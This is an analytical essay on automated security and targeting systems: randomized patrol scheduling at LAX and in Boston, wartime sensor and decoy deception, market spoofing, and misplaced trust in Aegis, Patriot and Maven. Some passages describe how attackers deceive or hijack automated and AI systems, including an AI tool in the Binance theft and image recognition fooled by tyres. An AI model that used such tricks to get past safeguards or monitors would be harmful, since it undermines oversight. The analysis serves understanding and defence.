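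Even that would miss overrides that change only the order of the assignments. Suppose the guard never covers the second target two days running, but goes there on half of the days that follow a day at the first. She still covers the first target on two-thirds of days, but an attacker who knows where she was yesterday can now gain an average of 1 a day, as much as if she stood at the first target every day. After a day at the second target she is always at the first, so he attacks the second and gains 1. After a day at the first she is equally likely to be at either, so he attacks the first and gains 2 half the time.

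### What happened at the airport

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that gave every option the same probability. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams assigned with equal probability scored −1.47. If the payoffs are right, choosing the probabilities well helped more than doubling the number of dog teams.

However, they calculated these scores from ARMOR's own model, with attackers who behave as the model assumes. ARMOR picks the best schedule according to that model, so with equal numbers of dogs it could not have scored lower. The schedules also hardly changed when the researchers varied the mix of two attacker types between 10 and 90 per cent. This is reassuring about mistakes in judging who is likely to attack, but less so about mistakes in valuing the targets. Pita, Jain and colleagues accept in *Using Game Theory for Los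 Angeles Airport Security* that ARMOR guarantees the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs only if the payoffs are accurate.

The schedules varied in practice. In two sample weeks, one checkpoint's share of the total rose from about 5 per cent to 24 per cent, and another's from zero to 14 per cent. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. A senior airport police officer told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, and cited ARMOR as a key reason. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. The arrests show that checkpoints catch people, but not that random placement catches more, without a count from the old alternating schedule for comparison.

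### PROTECT and the imperfect attacker

The Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. An and colleagues explain that its developers first treated each target in the port as a separate stop. This approach required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, did not account for a crew watching several targets at once, and seemed to micromanage the crews. The developers therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. Each patrol leaves the base, visits a series of areas and returns within a time limit. In each area, the crew carries out a shorter or longer activity. Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker but leave time for fewer areas.

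A firm of risk analysts valued the targets by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause. If a patrol's activity stops an attack on a target with probability A, the Coast Guard's expected payoff from an attack there is

A × R + (1 − A) × P

where R is its payoff if the attack fails and P its payoff if the attack succeeds. In the developers' example, R is 150, P is −50 and A is one half, so the expected payoff is 50. For simplicity, they treated Boston as a zero-sum game.

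PROTECT first works out how often to use each combination of areas and activities. It then picks the order of the visits and the starting hour at random. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) report in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* that the program runs on computers with no network connection, which makes the schedule harder to steal.

ARMOR assumes that an attacker always picks the target that is best for him. PROTECT uses quantal response, a model of people who usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The attacker chooses target i with probability

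q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j)

where U_i is his expected payoff from attacking target i, given how well the Coast Guard covers it, and the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how reliably he finds the best target. At zero he picks blindly, and as λ grows he almost always picks the best. If one target is worth 2 to him and the only other is worth nothing, he chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time when λ is 0.5, 95 per cent when it is 1.5 and 99.97 per cent when it is 4.

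After consulting Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour, the developers decided that λ was probably between 0.5 and 4. They set it at 1.5 because the resulting schedule did best on average against simulated attackers across that range. They did not base the choice on a record of attacks.

This matters if the attacker has good software. In the two-target game, a guard who believed that λ was 1.5 would cover the first target about 75 per cent of the time. An attacker with that λ would still choose the first target about 41 per cent of the time, even though the second is now better for him, and her average loss would fall from 0.67 to 0.65. Against an attacker who always finds the better target, her loss would rise to 0.75, so she stands to lose about four times as much from being wrong as she gains from being right. A planning program could easily prevent the attacker's mistakes that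 she is counting on.

### Boston before and after

Shieh (2012) compares Coast Guard patrols over several weeks before and after the introduction of the PROTECT scheduling software. The human schedules had a weekly lull, and some valuable areas got more visits than lesser ones on some days and fewer on others, although their value had not changed. With PROTECT, the lull disappeared and the valuable areas consistently got more visits. The comparison is not exact, because the developers redrew the patrol areas between the two periods, and the Coast Guard obscured the numbers for security. Still, the disappearance of the lull is the most direct field evidence that the software removed a pattern an attacker could have used.

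Some users thought the program was broken. One complained that it kept sending crews to the same area, but that area was worth about ten times as much as the ones crews rarely visited, so the program was right to favour it. Another noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has about an 8 per cent chance of never coming up, so on average nearly two hours will be missing. The developers had to write a plain-language briefing on probability. If an officer had tried to correct the schedule by spreading the starting hours evenly, it would have become easier to predict, because an attacker could have ruled out hours that had already come up.

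The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess the port before and after PROTECT. The team tried to see the port as someone linked to al-Qaeda would, given that person's intentions, skills and resources. It concluded that the patrols had become a better deterrent, but Shieh gives no figures. The team was not independent, because its advice had helped persuade the developers to stop assuming that attackers are perfectly rational. The team had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so any improvement could have come from that guidance as well as from the schedules.

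Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity in the port. Afterwards crews reported some, and port businesses remarked that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", although the number of boats had not increased. An and colleagues count the reports as support for the program. But crews may have started recording activity they had previously let pass, which seems quite likely given that there had been no reports at all. Crime could also have increased.

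### Schedules that go wrong

Real patrols don't always follow their schedules, for example when a crew has to respond to an emergency. Shieh simulated three kinds of error and compared PROTECT with a maximin schedule, which is designed for a perfect attacker. Without errors, PROTECT had done better than the maximin schedule over the range of λ that the developers considered realistic.

The first simulation raised or lowered how often crews actually covered each target by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. Both schedules did worse, but PROTECT did better than the maximin schedule at every value of λ tested, from 0 to 6. A maximin schedule leaves several targets equally attractive, so random errors are likely to weaken at least one of them, and the attacker goes there. PROTECT's schedule usually has a single weakest target, so errors at the others matter less.

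In the second simulation, the attacker observed the patrols inaccurately. PROTECT's results improved, because an attacker who overestimates the protection at the weakest target may choose a better-defended one. The maximin schedule's results stayed about the same or got worse. In the third simulation, Shieh changed the attacker's payoffs but not the Coast Guard's. Both schedules improved because the attacker no longer wanted exactly what would hurt the Coast Guard most. PROTECT still did better than the maximin schedule.

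We can learn little from the third result about mistakes in the Coast Guard's own values. If the Coast Guard underrates a target, it will cover that target too little, as the guard did when she thought her second target was worth 1 instead of 2. The errors in all three simulations were random, but an attacker who phones in a false emergency can choose when a crew leaves its patrol and which target it leaves open. An attacker who watches with cameras and analyses the recordings with software will also make fewer of the errors that helped PROTECT in the second simulation.

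### Modelling the attacker's mistakes or limiting their cost

Researchers who had worked on these systems disagreed about whether to model the attacker's behaviour. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes two competing approaches. One predicts how people choose, as PROTECT does, and the other protects the defender against the attacker's mistakes without predicting them.

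An and colleagues describe an online experiment that provided part of the case for predicting how attackers behave. Participants played the attacker and chose one of eight targets protected by three guards, knowing the payoffs and the odds of meeting a guard at each target. They started with $8, gained or lost 10 cents a point, and finished with about $14 on average. The researchers tested five ways of placing the guards in seven games with different payoffs. In all seven, quantal response did better than the method that assumes a perfect attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

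Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed the alternative, an algorithm called MATCH. It looks for the best schedule that also meets this condition for every mistake the attacker could make:

defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's loss

The number β sets how much harm the defender will tolerate from an attacker's mistake, relative to what he loses by it. Suppose the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1 if he attacks his best target, while he gains 2.9 and she loses 5 if he attacks another. A schedule that assumes a perfect attacker ignores the second target, but if he chose it by mistake, he would lose only 0.1 and she would lose an extra 4. With β set to 1, MATCH would reject that schedule and look for one in which she lost no more from such a mistake than he did. A schedule based on a quantal response model with λ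 at 1.5 would allow for a 46 per cent chance of his choosing the second target, if these were the only two.

*Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) reports that MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in tests with more than 100 sets of payoffs. One possible reason was a poor choice of λ for quantal response. The researchers took 15 of the games that MATCH had won clearly, used data on people's choices to re-estimate λ for each, and compared the two again. MATCH still won, although nobody had tuned its parameter, β. The retest shows that a better λ is not enough for quantal response to win those games, but it does not show how the two would compare in general, because the researchers chose only games that MATCH had already won.

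Nguyen and colleagues suspect that quantal response did worse than MATCH because it assumes that people are drawn to targets with a high expected payoff. People may instead weigh the reward, the penalty and the chance of capture in some other way. If so, a model that better reflects how people choose targets might outperform MATCH.

In a zero-sum game, MATCH produces an ordinary maximin strategy, because any mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff raises the defender's by the same amount, so MATCH's condition always holds. The developers modelled Boston as zero-sum, so their choice there was between quantal response and maximin. In other games, MATCH has the advantage of not needing an estimate of how often the attacker errs, which is hard to make if nobody knows what software he has. But MATCH and quantal response were both tested on people choosing unaided, and an attacker whose computer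 finds the best target would make few of the mistakes that either method prepares for.

### Years without an attack

The evaluations of ARMOR and PROTECT include no terrorist attack, successful or foiled, so they can't show how the schedules affect attacks. A period without attacks proves little by itself. If terrorists attempted an attack on a port once every 20 years on average, and the patrols deterred nobody, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of five years without an attempt. If the patrols halved the risk, the chance would be 88 per cent.

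Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the programs. Pita, An and Shieh all helped build the systems they evaluated, and the mock attackers worked for the Coast Guard. An outside team could run a stronger test by using the best available software to try to predict where crews would be each day for a month, based on the previous year's patrol records. If its predictions were better than the intended odds allow, the schedule would have a pattern that an attacker could use. The test would need no real attack, and it would check the schedule as crews carried it out, including their overrides.

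Both agencies kept their programs after the first trials. An and colleagues reported that ARMOR was still in use in 2013. The Coast Guard extended PROTECT to New York in early 2012 and then to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. These accounts suggest that officers found random schedules practical enough to keep using, but they are more than a decade old and don't show whether either program is still running.

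Later programs dealt with more frequent crimes. In April 2014, rangers in Uganda tested one, PAWS, on anti-poaching patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park. The Coast Guard used another, MIDAS, to protect fisheries. MIDAS draws on both sides of the earlier dispute, since it models attackers who make mistakes but plans for the worst case when the attacker's type is uncertain. Poaching and illegal fishing are common enough for researchers to compare a model's predictions with what offenders do, which is hardly possible with terrorism at a single port. But patrols mostly find offences where they look, so a program trained on their reports may underestimate the risk in places it seldom sends them.

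## Records of opponents deceiving automated systems

In Operation Igloo White, from 1967 to 1973, the United States used sensors and computers to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. There were known attempts to outwit this system, but none are known against the patrol programs in Los Angeles and Boston.

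### Igloo White

American aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the known parts of the trail. Most detected either the sounds of engines and voices or vibrations in the ground. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre in Thailand, which passed targets to the commanders who sent the bombers.

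Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) explains how the centre turned sensor signals into targets. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each would survive the fall. When the sensors in a string went off one after another, the centre could work out a convoy's direction and speed. For example, if a truck takes a minute to travel between two sensors 400 metres apart, it is moving at 24 kilometres an hour and will reach a point 8 kilometres further on in 20 minutes. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They dropped bombs that covered a wide area because nobody had seen the trucks.

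The system treated a series of signals in the right order as a convoy. Thunder, rain and frogs caused false alarms. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool devices that detected people by smell. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports these tricks without figures for how often they worked.

Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, a North Vietnamese officer, said that his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the planes came in less steeply and what they dropped seemed to take longer to land. Troops could then search for the sensors and destroy or avoid them. They could also have played recordings of truck noise to the sensors, but this seems to be a historian's guess, not based on any recorded instance.

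Captured soldiers and defectors told interrogators that they had orders to walk quietly, whisper, and burn or stab any sensor they found. They seemed to think that the sensors mainly listened, and did not know that tilting one far enough would switch it off. These were foot soldiers, so truck drivers may have known more. American planners had worried since 1966 that the enemy would jam the radio link between the sensors and the aircraft. By September 1971 the surveillance centre knew of no attempt to jam it, although American aircraft jamming enemy radar had sometimes blocked the sensors' signals by accident.

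North Vietnam probably gained more by avoiding the sensors than by deceiving them. In 1971 the strings of sensors covered only 3.5 per cent of the roads in Laos that trucks could use, and the road network kept growing by a mile or two a day even when the bombing was heaviest. The North Vietnamese hid roads under bamboo trellises, according to HistoryNet, and late in the war they moved tanks all the way south without being detected. Drivers also set out just before dark, when daytime air patrols had thinned and the gunships that hunted trucks at night were still too easy to see. *Project CHECO Southeast Asia Report. Igloo White July 1968* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force study, judged the system satisfactory for monitoring enemy supply routes. That is consistent with this evidence, because a string of sensors can count the traffic on its own road well and still miss everything on the next road.

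### The dispute over truck kills

The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. But HistoryNet puts the number of trucks in Laos in that last season at 2,500 to 3,000, so the Air Force would have had to hit the whole fleet about seven times. Senate staff noted that the claim also greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

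The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972), a secret memorandum released in 2010, compared the claims with estimates of North Vietnam's imports and stocks:

| Trucks, 1965–71 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported destroyed | 54,319 |
| Reported damaged | 26,816 |
| Losses after the CIA's discount | about 47,600 |
| Estimated imports | 36,400 |
| Stock in the early years of the war | 10,000–12,000 |
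| Stock in early 1972 | 18,000–23,000 |

The discount counted 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. Overall it removed about 41 per cent of the claims, not the 75 per cent that Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

Even the discounted losses look too high. If North Vietnam started with 10,000 to 12,000 trucks, imported 36,400 and ended with 18,000 to 23,000, it lost between 23,400 and 30,400 from all causes, including breakdowns. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the discounted figure. The CIA acknowledged that the losses might be overstated, but said it might also have missed some imports.

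Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported, so the claims were at least not absurd. But if American aircraft had destroyed about as many trucks as arrived, the stock of trucks could hardly have doubled unless imports were well above the CIA's estimates.

The inflated claims do not measure how well the North Vietnamese deceived the system, because they cover every kind of air strike, including those by gunships that found their own targets, and rest mainly on what pilots thought they had hit. Crews bombing at night on the centre's calculations often saw only the flashes of their own bombs. Major General Alton Slay doubted that anyone could prove these strikes had destroyed a single truck. The claims do show how hard it was for the Americans to notice a failure,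 since a bomb on an empty road and a bomb on a convoy could produce the same report.

The United States spent more than $2 billion on the sensors, computers, guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year running the system. North Vietnam's allies replaced its trucks. Thomas Thayer, who ran a Pentagon office that analysed the war, estimated that more than two-thirds of the supplies sent down the trail reached the battlefield.

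### Decoys

North Vietnam also built dummy anti-aircraft guns. The CIA's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance* describes them as small A-shaped frames, probably wooden, with poles for barrels. At some sites the builders partially camouflaged the dummies, because an uncamouflaged gun would have looked suspicious.

Missile crews deceived the American aircraft that hunted them. According to Air Force Magazine (1987), the missile radar gave off a distinctive signal just before a launch, and the aircraft listened for it. The missile crews learned to send the signal without launching. They also learned to launch first and switch on the tracking radar at the last moment, so the warning came too late. The aircrews could not ignore the signal after a few false alarms, because the next one might be real.

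The CIA's study includes only the dummy guns that analysts recognised. They would have recorded a perfect dummy as a real gun. If analysts find 20 dummies, the true number could be 25 or 200, and they cannot tell which from the photographs alone. Secrecy also distorts the evidence. A side that has found a good trick has reason to keep quiet while it still works. It has reason to boast once the trick stops working, or when boasting might make the enemy doubt real targets. The victim may hide a deception out of embarrassment, or blame deception for misses that were caused by bad aim.

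Records of the 1999 Kosovo war leave it unclear how well decoys worked. NATO pilots, mostly flying high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, looked for Yugoslav army vehicles with cameras and heat sensors. People chose the targets, so the case tests sensors and human judgment more than automation. The Yugoslavs put out dummy tanks and guns. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000) reported that they also stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge, and that NATO "destroyed" it many times. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said after the war that aircraft had hit 93 tanks. Newsweek reported that Air Force investigators had found only 14 destroyed tanks. Decoys might explain some of the difference, but so might strikes that were reported more than once, tanks that were hit and later repaired, and wrecks that the Yugoslavs had towed away.

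In Ukraine the best-known decoys are wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Russian drones looked for launchers and sent their positions to ships armed with cruise missiles. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the copies had drawn at least ten of these missiles within a few weeks. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in reporting a high number. Whatever the exact figure, if Ukraine had one copy for every real launcher and the Russians could not tell them apart, half the missiles would hit copies.

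Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify the object as an aircraft. Of these examples, this one comes closest to deceiving a machine that identifies targets by itself. But Moore gave no error rates, and nobody outside the two armies can say how many attacks the tyres prevented.

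### Fake orders in a financial market

Stock and futures exchanges record every order, so they provide better evidence of deception than battlefields do. Many trading programs track the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. If sellers want to sell much more than buyers want to buy, the programs predict a fall in price and adjust their own offers. A trader can exploit this by spoofing, which means placing orders he intends to cancel before anyone accepts them.

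Navinder Sarao deceived automated trading systems from his parents' house in London. In a 2015 complaint, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission said his program placed several very large sell orders in a contract that tracks the American stock market. The program kept them slightly above the best available price, where they were unlikely to sell, and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May 2010, the orders were worth around $200 million at their height and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. If genuine buy and sell orders had been equal, fake orders at the top of that range would have made the selling side look 41 per cent larger than the buying side. The program replaced or changed the orders more than 19,000 times that day, and the Commission put Sarao's profit at about $879,000.

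A few minutes after Sarao switched the program off, American share prices collapsed, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The plea and the order records establish what he did and why, but not that he caused the crash.

An official report of September 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, had given a different explanation. A fund had told a program to sell 75,000 of the same contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster without anyone deceiving it. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and found no good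 evidence that Sarao's orders had caused the collapse. The safest conclusion is that Sarao, with a modified trading program, could repeatedly mislead much richer firms' machines for a profit, but that his part in the crash was probably small.

### Turning a defence against its owner

An attacker can sometimes use a security program to harm the person it is meant to protect. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop strangers from guessing, but the lock works the same way no matter who enters them. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes in its catalogue of software weaknesses how people exploited this on eBay. The auction site displayed the username of the highest bidder. Near the end of an auction, a rival entered three wrong passwords under that username. eBay locked the account, and its owner could not respond to the rival's next bid. The method is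 easy to verify, but the entry does not give the number of auctions won this way.

An attacker can lock people out of their accounts without breaking into anything. If three failed logins lock an account for half an hour, 144 wrong passwords a day will keep it locked permanently. Keeping a thousand employees locked out would take fewer than two attempts a second.

Programs that defend whole networks can fail in the same way. If a company's program blocks any address that sends hostile traffic, an attacker who can forge an important supplier's address can get the supplier blocked by sending hostile traffic that appears to come from it. If the program can also disconnect the company's own computers, the attacker can try to make healthy ones look infected.

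Limiting the program's authority reduces the damage from a faked infection but slows the response to a real one. If the program may disconnect only 20 computers an hour without a person's approval, an attacker who fakes an infection on 500 of them will shut down 20 in the first hour. If the infection is real, 480 infected computers will still be running after that hour unless someone approves faster action. The right limit depends on which attack is more likely, and an attacker who learns the limit can choose the attack it was not set for.

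In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) warns that AI defenders can be deceived and manipulated. If many organisations rely on the same AI defender, a weakness in its preferred methods could expose all of them at once. Lohn adds that developers could reduce this risk by instructing the system to vary its methods. Organisations that have removed their manual controls, or whose staff have forgotten how to use them, will find it harder to keep operating when the AI fails.

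An attacker can also take over an AI tool inside the victim's organisation. In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, published the same month, describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

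How much the tool mattered is open to argument. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool may still have been essential, if the thieves had no other way past the last barrier, or it may have saved them only a few days. The answer depends on what the tool had permission to do and whether an employee's stolen account would have worked as well. The thieves also used sham interviews to deceive people.

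### Changing the contest

So far, opponents have mostly fed systems false signals or hidden from them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving one military problem, a capable adversary will try to present a different one. They also expect him to target human judgment, because an automated force depends on people to decide what its predictions are for. He might spread disinformation, try to divide allies, or offer targets that are easy to identify but hard to justify striking. If he puts a headquarters next to a school, for example, the software may locate the headquarters perfectly, but officers, lawyers and politicians may still disagree over whether to fire. Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars between automated forces could become longer and less decisive, contrary to the common expectation that AI will speed them up.

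The essay presents this part as speculation, but the war in Vietnam fits it fairly well. The United States built Igloo White to find trucks. North Vietnam needed few supplies in the south as long as it could choose when to fight, and when stocks ran low its troops could avoid battle and wait. Getting better at finding trucks could not change that. Meanwhile, the war lost support in the United States for reasons that had little to do with sensors. But changing the contest can also hurt the side that does it. When North Vietnam invaded in 1972, its army had to fight continuously and used up supplies far faster, which made American bombing much more effective.

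The users of these systems also adapt. In 1971 the Igloo White centre tested a sensor that detected the ignition of petrol engines. Technicians heard trucks 6 per cent of the time when they switched on their microphones at random, and 50 per cent of the time when they listened only after a nearby engine sensor had gone off. By then the North Vietnamese were using more diesel vehicles, which the sensor could not detect, and the centre began asking for sensors that combined several methods.

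Keeping people in charge would not have prevented most of these deceptions. Pilots bombed the plastic bridge, and crews listening for missile radar fell for the false signals. Lohn concedes that people are often the weakest part of computer security, but notes that an attacker cannot easily control them digitally. An attacker may have to deceive each person separately, whereas a trick that beats one copy of a program usually beats every copy, as the cyclic attack did with KataGo. People can also change their minds during an attack if they have time to notice something is wrong.

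David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his objections, which centred on time. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flown out to ships by helicopter. The Igloo White centre had years to make such repairs, and the developers of Libratus had a night between sessions. Parnas expected a nuclear missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes, too short to correct a program that had started shooting at decoys.

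## Records of military decision support and misplaced trust

Commanders sometimes have only minutes to catch a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, had less than four minutes to decide whether an aircraft flying towards his ship was about to attack it. He fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655. No enemy had deceived the crew, and the ship's computers held correct information about the airliner.

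### The Vincennes and the Patriot

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. In the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily along a commercial route and sent a civilian identification code. But men in the control room had reported that it was descending and picking up speed, and that it had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

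An operator had left his code-reading equipment aimed at the airport at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds. Military planes also used the airport, so the false code probably came from one on the ground. The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty found no fault in the equipment and thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted what the men read. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its large screens did not show altitude, so the captain depended on what others called out.

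Kahn and colleagues go further than the official findings when they describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Aegis displayed the altitude and the code, but it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and military planes can send the same type of code. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted it, so the case is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it first appears. Still, Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

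In 2003 crews made the opposite mistake with the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the software's broad definition of one. The device that should have identified the plane as friendly was probably not working.

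The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

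Ten days later, Patriots misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In between, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his plane. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably so, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties.

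With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate can kill people. If the software mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms in the whole war, alongside nine real ones. Nine of those eleven alarms would be correct, which is often enough to teach a crew to fire every time. The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not a war like this one, and recommended giving operators more control.

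No single order about how much to trust the machine would have been right for both crews, since more trust might have saved Flight 655 and less might have saved the Tornado. A second opinion would have helped more. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was also tracking Flight 655 and had judged that it was not a threat. A headquarters with a wider view of the air traffic might have recognised the Tornado.

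An enemy could exploit either weakness. If the Navy had told its crews to trust civilian codes after 1988, an attacking fighter could have sent one. If a Patriot crew is more likely to fire on friendly planes when it is cut off from headquarters, an enemy without an air force can endanger those planes by jamming the crew's radio.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports to find possible targets and rank them. Kahn and colleagues repeat Emelia Probasco's claim, from a 2024 study, that with Maven about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

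If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the human labour. The reduction doesn't matter for work such as copying coordinates from one computer to another. But some of the 2,000 also looked at the targets, and one of them might have noticed a playground. Comparing staff numbers and output doesn't show how many wrong targets each group would have let through.

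The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

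Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, so those rates measure how fast the forces struck, not how fast anyone reviewed the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not break this down by task.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He also thought that leaders had mistaken the pace of strikes for progress towards winning. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told the White House the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still fighting in November. Maven may have worked well, but deciding what the strikes were meant to achieve required judgment, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, which faster targeting could not supply.

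### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Early Iranian reports gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

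The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website, but data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon's target information, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly used that data to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

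The old label may have remained partly because few people were watching Iran's navy. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials also added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them.

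CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were built into the platform on which officers developed the targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these accounts are right, the commanders relied on the database's label and ignored warnings about it. Automation bias would explain only their reliance on the label, and only if they believed it was correct. They may instead have known it could be wrong and accepted the risk.

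The rules allowed that decision because they let commanders approve a target while a warning was still unresolved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. That argument applies whether a person or a program made the mistake.

### What is disputed about Maven's part

Nobody outside the government can yet say how much Maven contributed. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the unpublished investigation blamed both old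 intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself.

A program can recommend a building as a target, and a commander can then approve it. There are no public figures on how often commanders rejected Maven's bad recommendations, so it is unclear whether their approval was a meaningful check on the program.

Without the software, officers working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label. But they would have got through fewer targets, and might have left out a naval base that was low on the list or spent longer on it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that copies the existing procedure can make the same error faster.

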